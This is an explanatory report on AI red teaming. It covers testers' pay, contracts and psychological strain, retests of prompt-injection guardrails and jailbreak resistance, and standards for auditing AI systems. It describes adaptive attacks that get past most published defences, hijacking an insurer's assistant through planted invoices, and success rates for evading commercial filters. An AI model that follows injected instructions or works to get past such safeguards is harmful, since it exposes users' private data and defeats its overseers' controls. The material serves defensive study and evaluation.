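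A bounty shifts the risk of failure to the tester. If a bounty is worth $10,000 and a researcher has a one in 20 chance of winning it after 40 hours' work, the expected pay is $500, or $12.50 an hour, and the most likely result is no pay. The developer gets the work cheaply but learns little about which attacks have been tried, because testers rarely write up failed attacks unless they are paid to.

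Data-labour firms such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI recruit freelancers to produce training and test data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes Mercor's recruitment of a writer called Katya. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera, and she then had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers and now says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

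Workers hired in bulk often follow detailed rules about what counts as harmful. Blum (2025) reported that Surge AI had left its safety guidelines for workers open to the public, a few months after Scale AI made a similar mistake. Surge told workers to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety. The rule is defensible because a chatbot that repeats such a claim isn't helping anyone do harm, though a critic quoted by Blum objected to it. The guidelines give these workers little discretion, while OpenAI's outside experts often get open-ended instructions and can explore the model as they like.

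Small contractors may offer more contact with the people who use the results. Trajectory Labs advertised for a freelance red teamer to work at least 30 hours a week for an unnamed AI security startup, with direct access to its founders. Trajectory Labs wanted applicants who had already jailbroken models, so a good contest record would probably help.

### What the work pays

Mercor publishes more pay figures for this work than most hirers do. The table uses four of its adverts: *AI Red Team* (2025), *AI Safety Red Teamer*, *LLM Red Team Specialist* and *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026). Despite its title, the last of these, which appeared on a Canadian government job board, is for safety testers.

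| Job | Aimed at | Advertised hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI red teamer | "Novice" testers | $54–$111 |
| AI safety red teamer | People with at least five years' experience | $70–$84 |
| LLM red team specialist | Researchers with at least one year's experience | $60–$90 |
| AI safety expert | English and Swedish speakers | $48–$62 |

These rates don't closely follow experience. The advert for novices has the highest maximum, $111, though presumably few novices get that much. It is also the oldest of the dated adverts, so rates may have fallen since, but four adverts are too few to show a trend.

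A tester paid $70 to $84 an hour earns $560 to $672 for an eight-hour day, less than a third of the £1,600 (about $2,100) day rate used to estimate the insurer's fee. The developer saves less than the difference because Mercor adds its own charge. A consultancy's rate also covers management, insurance and a finished report.

The specialist job is more like ordinary employment. The specialist works about 35 hours a week for a staffing company called Cincinnatus, alongside researchers at an AI lab, looking for tasks on which models are "quietly wrong". A full year of this work would pay $109,000 to $164,000, more than most salaried jobs at 10a Labs but less than DeepMind's senior security post. Much of the work is finding mistakes in coding and analysis, so it overlaps only partly with security assessment.

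A freelancer's hourly rate is a poor guide to income because nobody guarantees the hours. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists waiting for work and unpaid training among the workers' complaints. A freelancer who is paid $77 an hour for 20 hours, but also spends five unpaid hours on training and waiting, earns about $62 an hour.

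Bulk workers outside rich countries probably earn much less than any of these adverts offer. Scale AI told AFP, the French news agency, that it pays at least the local minimum wage wherever it operates, but in many countries the minimum wage is a few dollars an hour or less. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, investigators contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50, nearly all of whom helped train language models. AlgorithmWatch accuses the industry of cutting wages to the bare minimum. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews are better evidence that low pay exists than of how common it is.

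### Sudden endings and disputed status

Katya's first Mercor project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told the team it was over. Mercor then offered her another project with 45 minutes' notice of the introductory call, which was on a Sunday evening. She never learned who the client was. This is one person's account, and it concerns ordinary AI training work rather than red teaming, but under the terms in Mercor's red teaming advert the company can also extend, shorten or end a project early.

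Mercor has also replaced a closed red teaming advert with a "talent network" that stays open whether or not Mercor has a matching project. This suits a company whose clients want people at short notice, but applicants may respond to an open advert and get no work.

Workers can also lose a project for using AI, which one contractor told Cox was the surest way to get dismissed quickly. Mercor confirmed that its contracts prohibit completing tasks with language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Reviewers rely on signs such as repetitive wording because their instructions describe AI detectors as unreliable. The instructions also forbid reviewers to tell workers why they suspect AI, which makes it hard for an innocent person to object. OffSec, by contrast, encourages candidates to use AI in its exam for red teamers. Both policies are reasonable, since a developer that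 wanted AI-written prompts could generate them itself for almost nothing.

The main legal dispute is over whether these workers are really independent contractors. According to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by the law firm King & Siegel, a San Francisco court has given preliminary approval to a settlement with people who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale disputed the claims. The settlement covers all such workers, so it isn't evidence about red teamers in particular.

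California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A company that sells AI training data might struggle to meet the second condition for people it hires to produce that data. Employees can claim overtime and other protections that contractors can't, which partly explains why Mercor's job through Cincinnatus is more secure than its freelance work at a similar hourly rate.

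### Secrecy and surveillance

There are good reasons for NDAs in this work. Testers may see an unreleased model, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that a newly discovered jailbreak could help criminals if it became widely known. But an NDA can also stop workers from describing bad conditions or saying that a developer ignored their findings. Cox kept his sources anonymous because they did not have permission to speak to the press.

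Secrecy also makes the work hard to study. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) note that NDAs often hide it and that few researchers, if any, had investigated it. Their paper proposes a workshop on who does red teaming, under what arrangements and how it affects them, and contains no data. Its authors included the people in charge of red teaming at Microsoft and OpenAI, which suggests that at least some of those who run this work take these questions seriously.

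*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) reports using the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, to obtain the employment contracts of people who remove harmful posts from online platforms. Freelance red teamers in Europe could probably make the same kind of request, which might offer a way around the secrecy. Their contracts would be better evidence of secrecy terms than interviews, which depend on a worker's memory or a company's description.

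Companies collect a lot of information about workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI hires freelancers. The complaints, filed with authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, challenge Outlier's identity checks and screen monitoring. *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (Euronews, 2026) summarised the accusation as spying on AI trainers. Scale rejected it the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Some checks are understandable when strangers handle confidential models from home, but the monitoring could still go further than the law allows.

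### What researchers have measured about psychological harm

Red teamers who test for harmful content may spend hours imagining how a racist or a child abuser would talk to a chatbot. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) provides the most relevant measurements of how this affects them. In the summer of 2023 it surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red team AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed did any red teaming, and four of them did only red teaming.

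The sample contained almost no freelancers of the kind Mercor hires. Of the 67 participants, 78% were full-time employees and 21% were full-time contractors. The researchers recruited partly through technology companies and their suppliers, so they may have missed people in the worst conditions.

On average, the whole group rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" and said nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who worked with the material for longer at a stretch slept worse (r = 0.43), with session length accounting for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. This correlation doesn't show that the work caused the worse sleep, since long hours of any kind might do the same.

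The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on this material, and a median of 1.5 hours at a time. Of the whole group, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it. If exposure is what matters, the red teamers may have been better off than the others, but nine people are too few to tell.

The interviews suggest a harm that measuring hours of exposure would miss. One red teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language, then discussed what they had learned with their team. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce something terrible, the worse they could feel about themselves. The researchers call this moral injury, meaning distress at having done something that violates one's own values. The evidence comes from people who do the job, but seven red teamers are too few to show how common the problem is.

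Another interviewee found a prepared list of prompts reassuring because someone else had thought of them. Such lists are a sensible way to protect testers, but they could weaken the test, as the team in NVISO's account found with its list of known jailbreaks.

### Harm inferred from other jobs

Most other claims about red teamers' mental health rest on comparisons. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, but does not study a new sample of red teamers. It cites a survey of 188 moderators in which 93% had moderate to severe distress, and an experiment in which people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual character, even though they knew it wasn't real. The effect was weaker when the character communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. The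 experiment shows that simulated cruelty can be stressful at the time, but does not show that it causes lasting illness.

Moderators may also see much more disturbing material than red teamers. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) includes 19 US moderators who spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and about 90% of them had handled material showing child abuse. Their work differs from that of a red teamer who works mostly with text for 15 hours a week. The comparison could still understate the harm to red teamers, because they have to invent the request as well as look at the result.

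Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) make that argument in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay that they say isn't based on a particular empirical study. They also warn against the common mistake of treating unused therapy as a sign of safety. Organisers of one red teaming event did this when nobody used the on-call therapists, but people may avoid therapy because of stigma or because they don't realise they need it.

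These papers provide less independent evidence than a reader might expect from their number. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all four that deal directly with red teamers, and the essay and the 2025 paper both cite *AURA* for what red teamers experience. The papers may still be right, but much of their argument depends on one small study and on newspaper accounts. Pendse and colleagues list nightmares among red teamers' symptoms, although nightmares were rare in the *AURA* survey.

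Some evidence suggests a better experience. Anthropic once paid several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot "behave badly" and measured their well-being. Pendse and colleagues report that these workers felt positive about the tasks. The crowdworkers resemble the freelancers in this workforce more than the *AURA* sample does, but they were answering questions from the company that paid them, and the result doesn't rule out later effects.

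Some red teamers have found the work distressing, but nobody knows what share of freelancers it harms. The risk probably depends heavily on the task. For example, someone who spends a week trying to make an insurer's AI assistant email the wrong medical letter is unlikely to suffer moral injury.

### Safeguards and what workers report

Scale AI says in *Scale's role in building a safer internet* that it warns Outlier's contributors about sensitive tasks, offers weekly wellness sessions and lets people leave a project without affecting their future work. It gave AFP a similar account and added that it has an anonymous hotline. Mercor also promises wellness support in its novice advert. Ahmad and colleagues call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial".

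Some workers dispute that these measures are enough. King & Siegel describe a lawsuit in which Outlier workers said they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, a student recalls being told that a project would contain no nudity or gore, then receiving a transcript of pornographic audio. A source told the newspaper that Scale shuts down tasks when workers flag inappropriate content and doesn't take on pornography projects. Both accounts could be true if unsuitable files got into an ordinary project by accident, but then Scale's claim that it always warns people in advance would be too strong.

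The right to refuse a task is also worth less to someone paid by the hour. A salaried tester who skips a disturbing assignment still gets paid, while a freelancer may lose the day's income even if the company imposes no penalty. Paying freelancers for a few hours after they opt out would make them freer to refuse, and it would cost little if few did so.

Offering therapy isn't enough. Everyone in the *AURA* survey said they had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. One worker said the sessions were a waste because they couldn't discuss problems from outside work.

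### Are outside testers worth hiring?

The best reason to hire outsiders is that they know things the developer's staff don't. Scientists helped OpenAI test whether its o1 models could plan biological experiments, which an ordinary security team couldn't have judged. Ahmad and colleagues expect the need for such experts to grow because more capable models' answers take more expertise to assess, which would favour specialists over workers hired in bulk.

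Gaps in language coverage are the cheapest to fill. At Mercor's rates, a Swedish speaker would earn at most $2,480 for a 40-hour week of testing. Even if Mercor charged the client twice that, the client would pay little to find out whether a safeguard that works in English fails in Swedish, as one did in Khmer during the Singapore contest.

The testers' claim to independence is weaker, because the lab picks them, pays them, limits what they see and decides what to publish. It does help that their careers don't depend on the product's launch, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. But they also acknowledge that early access to a model can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, so some testers may be reluctant to annoy the lab that provides it. Organisations that work inside labs, under agreements about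 what they can publish, have a better claim to independence than individual freelancers.

Limited access is a more basic problem for testing products. Mercor says in its red teaming advert that the work won't involve confidential information from any employer, client or institution. This may be standard wording to stop people bringing in their employers' secrets, but taken literally it would exclude the insurer's database and document index, where some of the worst flaws could be. A freelancer with only a chat window could test how the assistant responds to hostile text, but not whether the server keeps customers' records apart.

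High turnover brings in new perspectives, which OpenAI deliberately favours in later campaigns. One red teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues thought insiders tended to look where developers had already built defences. But newcomers have to learn how a system works before they can attack it well, and a project that ends after a few days wastes that effort. A developer could keep a few experienced testers and rotate the rest.

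Poor effort is harder to detect. One contractor told Cox about rating answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. In red teaming, a developer can check a reported failure by repeating the attack. But if a tester reports that nothing worked, the model may be safe or the tester may not have tried. The developer could plant a known weakness and see how many testers find it.

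## Retests of security claims made by researchers and vendors

Vendors and researchers usually report test results for their defences against prompt injection. The best check on those results is an adaptive attack, in which someone else attacks the defence and keeps revising the attack based on how the defence responds. These retests have mostly found much higher attack success rates than the original tests did, although the newest models resist attacks better than those of a year ago.

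### Twelve defences attacked again

The best-known retest is *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by a team mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested 12 published defences by attacking them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the retest achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

The table shows results for seven of them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack is a program that had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios.

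| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
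| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defenses did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, succeeded 96% of the time, compared with a reported 2%. Attacks on RPO worked up to 98% of the time, and those on Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel worked in every case.

Testing a defence with a fixed attack can give misleading results. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A vendor could put any filter in front of that model, run the attack and truthfully report a 0% success rate, although the rate would have been 0% without the filter.

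Some filters also made the agent much less useful. Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard switched on, down from 74%. PIGuard held up best of the seven filters on Gemini, perhaps partly because it blocked so much.

More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the program attempted, the program succeeded on 69% and at least one contestant succeeded on each. This comparison favours the contestants, because the program had one run at each scenario, while any number of people could try it. Only three people attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded on 75%.

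The contestants' success rates per attempt are harder to interpret. MELON cut the rate on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but with PromptGuard on, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the rise probably reflects which contestants attacked each version and what they had already learned.

The test design favours the attacker, which matters to a buyer. The attacking program could see each filter's confidence score, but a claimant uploading an invoice to the insurer's assistant could not. The researchers ignored cost because they wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences at all. They also warn against using their figures to rank the defences.

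The biggest gap in the retests is that they did not cover designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the scenarios, the attacks could not have succeeded against such designs. The results are therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, but they are not evidence about controls outside the model.

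Commercial bias doesn't seem to be a serious problem here, because several of the authors work for Google and were breaking a product it sells, Model Armor.

### Old attacks and revised ones

Researchers keep finding the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a web-browsing agent had come across, most of them on live websites. They replayed these against seven models on 1,024 tasks, then used a program to revise each failed attack, with up to 64 attempts per task.

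| Model | Original attack | After revision | Revised attacks that had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

On the original attacks, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look equally safe and Sonnet 5 looks worse than both. On the revised attacks, Sonnet 5 is easily the safest of the three. A fixed test can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as make them all look safer than they are.

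Other retests found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences. On a small open model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The paper proposes its own defence, so its authors had a reason to want existing ones to look weak, but their adaptive rates are lower than those in the 2025 retest. Before both retests, Zhan and colleagues had broken eight defences more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

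Part of the problem is that detectors can learn what a particular collection of attacks looks like. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, then tested them first on new examples from the same datasets and then on a dataset they had never seen. For one model, the chance that the detector rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text fell from 99.6% in the first test to 91.2% in the second, so it got the order wrong about 22 times as often (8.8% against 0.4%). Nobody was trying to evade these detectors. Fomin works for Zenity, an AI security company, but he tested detectors he had built himself.

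### Evidence on commercial guardrails

Independent retests of commercial guardrails are scarce. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) tested six protection systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. Evasion rates reached 100% in some cases and were lower in others. Its authors have links to Mindgard, which sells security testing.

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from vendors testing each other or themselves. *When Model Guardrails Break* (Suisa and Oxenberg, 2026) reported that 42% of 1,500 attacks got past AprielGuard, an open guardrail from ServiceNow. Suisa and Oxenberg work for Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI. An attack that gets past a guardrail may still fail, because the model behind it may refuse.

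The vendor Alice ranks its own detector first in its own benchmark, with a precision of 0.890 and an F1 score of 0.857. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were attacks, and F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught. These scores imply that the detector caught about 83% of the attacks. *Gate AI* (2026), another vendor's evaluation, says that published results in this market use improvised datasets and undisclosed thresholds, which makes products hard to compare.

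False alarms get less attention than missed attacks, but they may decide whether a customer keeps a filter switched on. Chen and colleagues asked leading models to identify web pages that contained injections. The most accurate, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 14–15% of clean pages. If it did the same with invoices and the insurer received 1,000 a day, staff would need to check about 140 clean ones. The researchers' own small detector wrongly flagged 1.4–7.4% of clean pages, depending on the page format. But it was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, so Fomin's result is a reason to expect worse performance on invoices.

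A model can also detect an attack and still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it when asked to look for one.

Some vendors have accepted the criticism of fixed tests and now sell adaptive ones. In June, Salivio (2026) reported in *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails* on a service that attacks a customer's guardrails adaptively.

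### What has changed with newer models

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1% of the attacks people wrote for Gray Swan's contest now work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, a team of 16 AI agents that share notes, and tested it on 100 scenarios with Google's separate filters switched off.

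Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 87% of the scenarios over the first 150 attempts and 66% over the full 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted in 1%. When a weaker Gemini model ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario over the first 150 attempts. A customer whose automated test finds no successful attacks therefore needs to know which model ran them.

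Jailbreaks have also become harder to find on some models. In December 2025, the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any harmful request, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies attributes such gains to investment in safeguards, since a model's general ability explains only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

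In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared four models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates with 95% confidence that finding one would cost at least $14,200.

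That figure applies to the kind of attacker FAR.AI modelled. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI states in its documentation that the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its launch, some within hours. The institute's testers had much more access than an ordinary customer, so the two results don't contradict each other.

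### Schulhoff's critique of the industry

Schulhoff, one of the main contributors to the 2025 retest, thinks much of the AI security industry sells little of value. He argues that every language model has weaknesses, so automated attack software will always find some. The vendor then offers a guardrail that it has tested on a fixed set of old prompts written to attack other models, which leaves the customer overconfident.

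The experiments support the last step best. Chen and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the 2025 retest, found the same gap between old attacks and revised ones. The experiments can't show how many vendors still rely on fixed prompts in private.

Schulhoff's claim that pretty much all automated tools work against any model or defence now looks too strong. The weaker attackers in Google DeepMind's experiment had no success against Gemini 4 Argon, and VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 200 attempts in one test of computer-use agents. A bigger budget might have broken either model, but a vendor's free scan won't always produce an alarming report.

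The account of the sale comes mostly from Schulhoff, who calls it "somewhat speculative" and supports it with conversations he had with unnamed people in the industry. Many startups sell both testing and guardrails, which fits his account, but there are no public figures on how many sales happen as he describes or how many customers regret them.

He also says, again without giving data, that 99% of companies' AI products face no real danger from these attacks. One of his exceptions is an assistant that reads incoming email and can send email. The insurer's assistant reads strangers' documents and can also send email, so his claim wouldn't cover it.

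Schulhoff also has a commercial interest, since his post advertises his course, the AIRTP+ exam and private testing by his team at HackAPrompt. If customers gave up on automated products, some of their money might go to people like him. That is a reason to check his claims, and his claim about fixed tests has held up when checked.

One of his technical claims has not held up. He originally recommended CaMeL with a large reservation, because he thought it worked by granting the agent only the permissions a request needed. An attacker could then still hijack any task that involved both reading and sending email. On 10 February 2026 he added a note saying that he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that this type of attack does not work against it. The correction strengthens the case for controls outside the model, which he already favoured.

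### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

One argument against guardrails is that an attacker can keep trying. The table uses the same calculation as the earlier example of 100 invoices, again assuming independent attempts. The first row, for example, is 1 − 0.999^5,000.

| Set-up | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.1% | 5,000 | 99.3% |
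| Filter that stops 99% of successes | 0.001% | 5,000 | 4.9% |
| Same filter | 0.001% | 500,000 | 99.3% |

The filter makes the attacker do 100 times as much work, but it doesn't make the system safe. How much it helps depends on the product. If the insurer let each customer upload 20 documents a day, the 5,000 attempts needed without the filter would take 250 days, and the 500,000 needed with it would take 68 years. A gang with 100 accounts could make 500,000 attempts in 250 days, though the insurer would hopefully notice before then. If attempts were unlimited and cost a cent each, the filter would only raise the attacker's cost from $50 to $5,000.

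Attack attempts are independent if each has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the earlier ones. Real attempts are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Probably some of the targets were much harder than others, and most of the extra attempts were made against those.

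The formula can also underestimate an attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. An attacker who finds an invoice that gets past the filter can also send it again, and the 99% protection no longer applies to that invoice.

Even a confirmed attack may do no harm. For example, a claimant who gets an insurer's AI assistant to write a silly reply has carried out a successful attack, but it costs the insurer almost nothing. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it made the model take a specified but harmless action, such as logging somebody's blood pressure. That is a sensible way to measure whether a model follows strangers' instructions, but it doesn't measure damage. Against Sonnet 5, 41% of the revised attacks that only had to alter its answer succeeded, compared with 8% of those that had to change a file, message or other stored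 data.

### What filters and other controls are worth

Defenders of guardrails mostly accept that attackers can get past them. In the talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, NCC Group consultant Brauchler (2025) said every guardrail "can and will be bypassed" and called guardrails an extra layer, not a main control. In *Lessons learned from OWASP* (2025), Blue41 recommends keeping guardrails because they make attacks harder, and adding software that monitors what agents do, which Blue41 sells.

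Schulhoff replies that guardrails didn't deter people in his contests, even when getting past them took a bit longer. But those people had entered specifically to get past them, and a fraudster with other options might well give up sooner.

The 2025 retest measured the extra effort but gave it little emphasis. Where the program succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts with no defence, 22 with Model Armor and 46 with PIGuard. Even PIGuard's three- to fourfold increase is small, and far below the hundredfold increase in the example above. These figures somewhat understate the effect because they exclude scenarios where the program never succeeded. FAR.AI's results suggest that the best-funded safeguards on frontier models increase the effort much more.

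The evidence for controls outside the model is more encouraging but more limited. Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent, which checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The retest used one small model and one handwritten attack, so a determined attacker might still get past Progent.

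*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks aimed at extracting planted secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The true leak rate is therefore probably below 0.02%, at least for similar attacks. However, looking for known secrets is easier than the insurer's task, in which the code would have to work out whether a medical letter belonged to the person about to receive it.

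CaMeL handles such problems by labelling each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, then checking the labels whenever the agent uses a tool. Narisetty and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. The agent with CaMeL processed nearly three times as much text, and CaMeL's developers found indirect ways for information to leak. The test used fixed attacks, so CaMeL still needs the kind of retest that the other defences failed.

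David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell guardrails. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He recommends making attacks harder, limiting what a hijacked system can do, and monitoring for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the remaining risk is still too high, he says, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

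Schulhoff similarly thinks companies should have their systems tested, but that everyone except the frontier labs should concentrate on the connection between the model and the software around it. Suppose the insurer has restricted its email tool to addresses already on file. A claimant's own address is on file, so a hijacked assistant could still send that claimant somebody else's medical letter. An assessor who tested the email tool directly would find this flaw quickly, and a programmer could fix it by allowing each record to go only to the customer it belongs to, a rule that would hold however the claimant worded the invoice.

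## Published assessments and attempts to set standards for assessors

Researchers can retest a published defence by attacking it themselves, but hardly anyone can repeat an assessment of a company's private system. Most people can judge the assessor's work only from the report, which they may not see.

### What reports leave out

Feffer and Sinha examined this problem in early 2024 by comparing six red teaming exercises. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the chatbots at DEF CON. The exercises differed in their purpose, the version of the system tested, the testers and their resources, and what happened to the findings.

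In two of the six exercises, red teaming lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and DEF CON entrants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some people with little time kept repeating an attack that worked easily, so harder attacks may have gone untried. The organisers published examples of harmful output from three exercises, and the full set of 38,961 attacks from only one. No organiser disclosed the full cost. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

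Six cases chosen from public reports are a small sample, and all predate today's agents. The paper's questions are still useful. They cover which version the testers attacked, which safeguards were on, what the testers could access, which risks they skipped, and who is responsible for the repairs. A report that answers none of these questions is hard to interpret, however many attacks it describes.

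The researchers also sorted 104 papers on red teaming by the type of harm studied. Sixty-nine covered only harms whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only harms that nearly everyone agrees a system should never cause, such as leaking private data. The insurer's main worry, a stranger receiving someone's medical letter, is of the second kind. A year later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that red teaming still focused narrowly on technical flaws in models.

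The most thorough recent review, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), assesses outside testing of frontier labs on seven dimensions, as of December 2025.

| Dimension | What they found |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers describe outside tests inconsistently and often omit the methods |
| Access | Most evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs |
| Rigour | Effort varies widely, and evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks |
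| Standardisation | Each test has its own confidential contract |
| Continuous monitoring | Evaluators test once, but developers keep changing the system |
| Scope | Most tests cover models, and few cover company practices |
| Scale and independence | Developers choose whether to take part, and evaluators need their goodwill |

Some developers don't name their evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessment without saying who did it. Readers then can't look up the evaluator's record or ask the evaluator what the tests involved, and other companies can't identify good evaluators to hire. It is a bigger problem when developers leave out the test methods, because then nobody can repeat the test or work out what it would have missed.

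Even evaluators may not know exactly which version of a model they tested. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models during evaluations, and that overloaded services have switched to weaker versions without notice.

Safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will manage risks, can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10% on having third parties repeat its tests of safeguards. The developer's framework mentioned external experts, but not their methods or the expertise they needed.

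Some secrecy is reasonable, but Brundage and colleagues think legitimate reasons explain only part of the gap. The two reports on WhatsApp's AI system support this view. Both firms stated how much time they had spent, and NCC Group listed what it hadn't covered, without disclosing anything that obviously endangered users.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit of a frontier lab. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

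| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus limited internal information | Gaps between policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, test logs, decision records and staff | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
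| AAL-3 | Years | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When they wrote, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

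The scheme's best feature is that it states what audits at each level can't detect. An AAL-1 auditor might write that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new cyberattacks. This claim is much narrower than "the system is safe", and it shows readers how much effort went into the evaluation.

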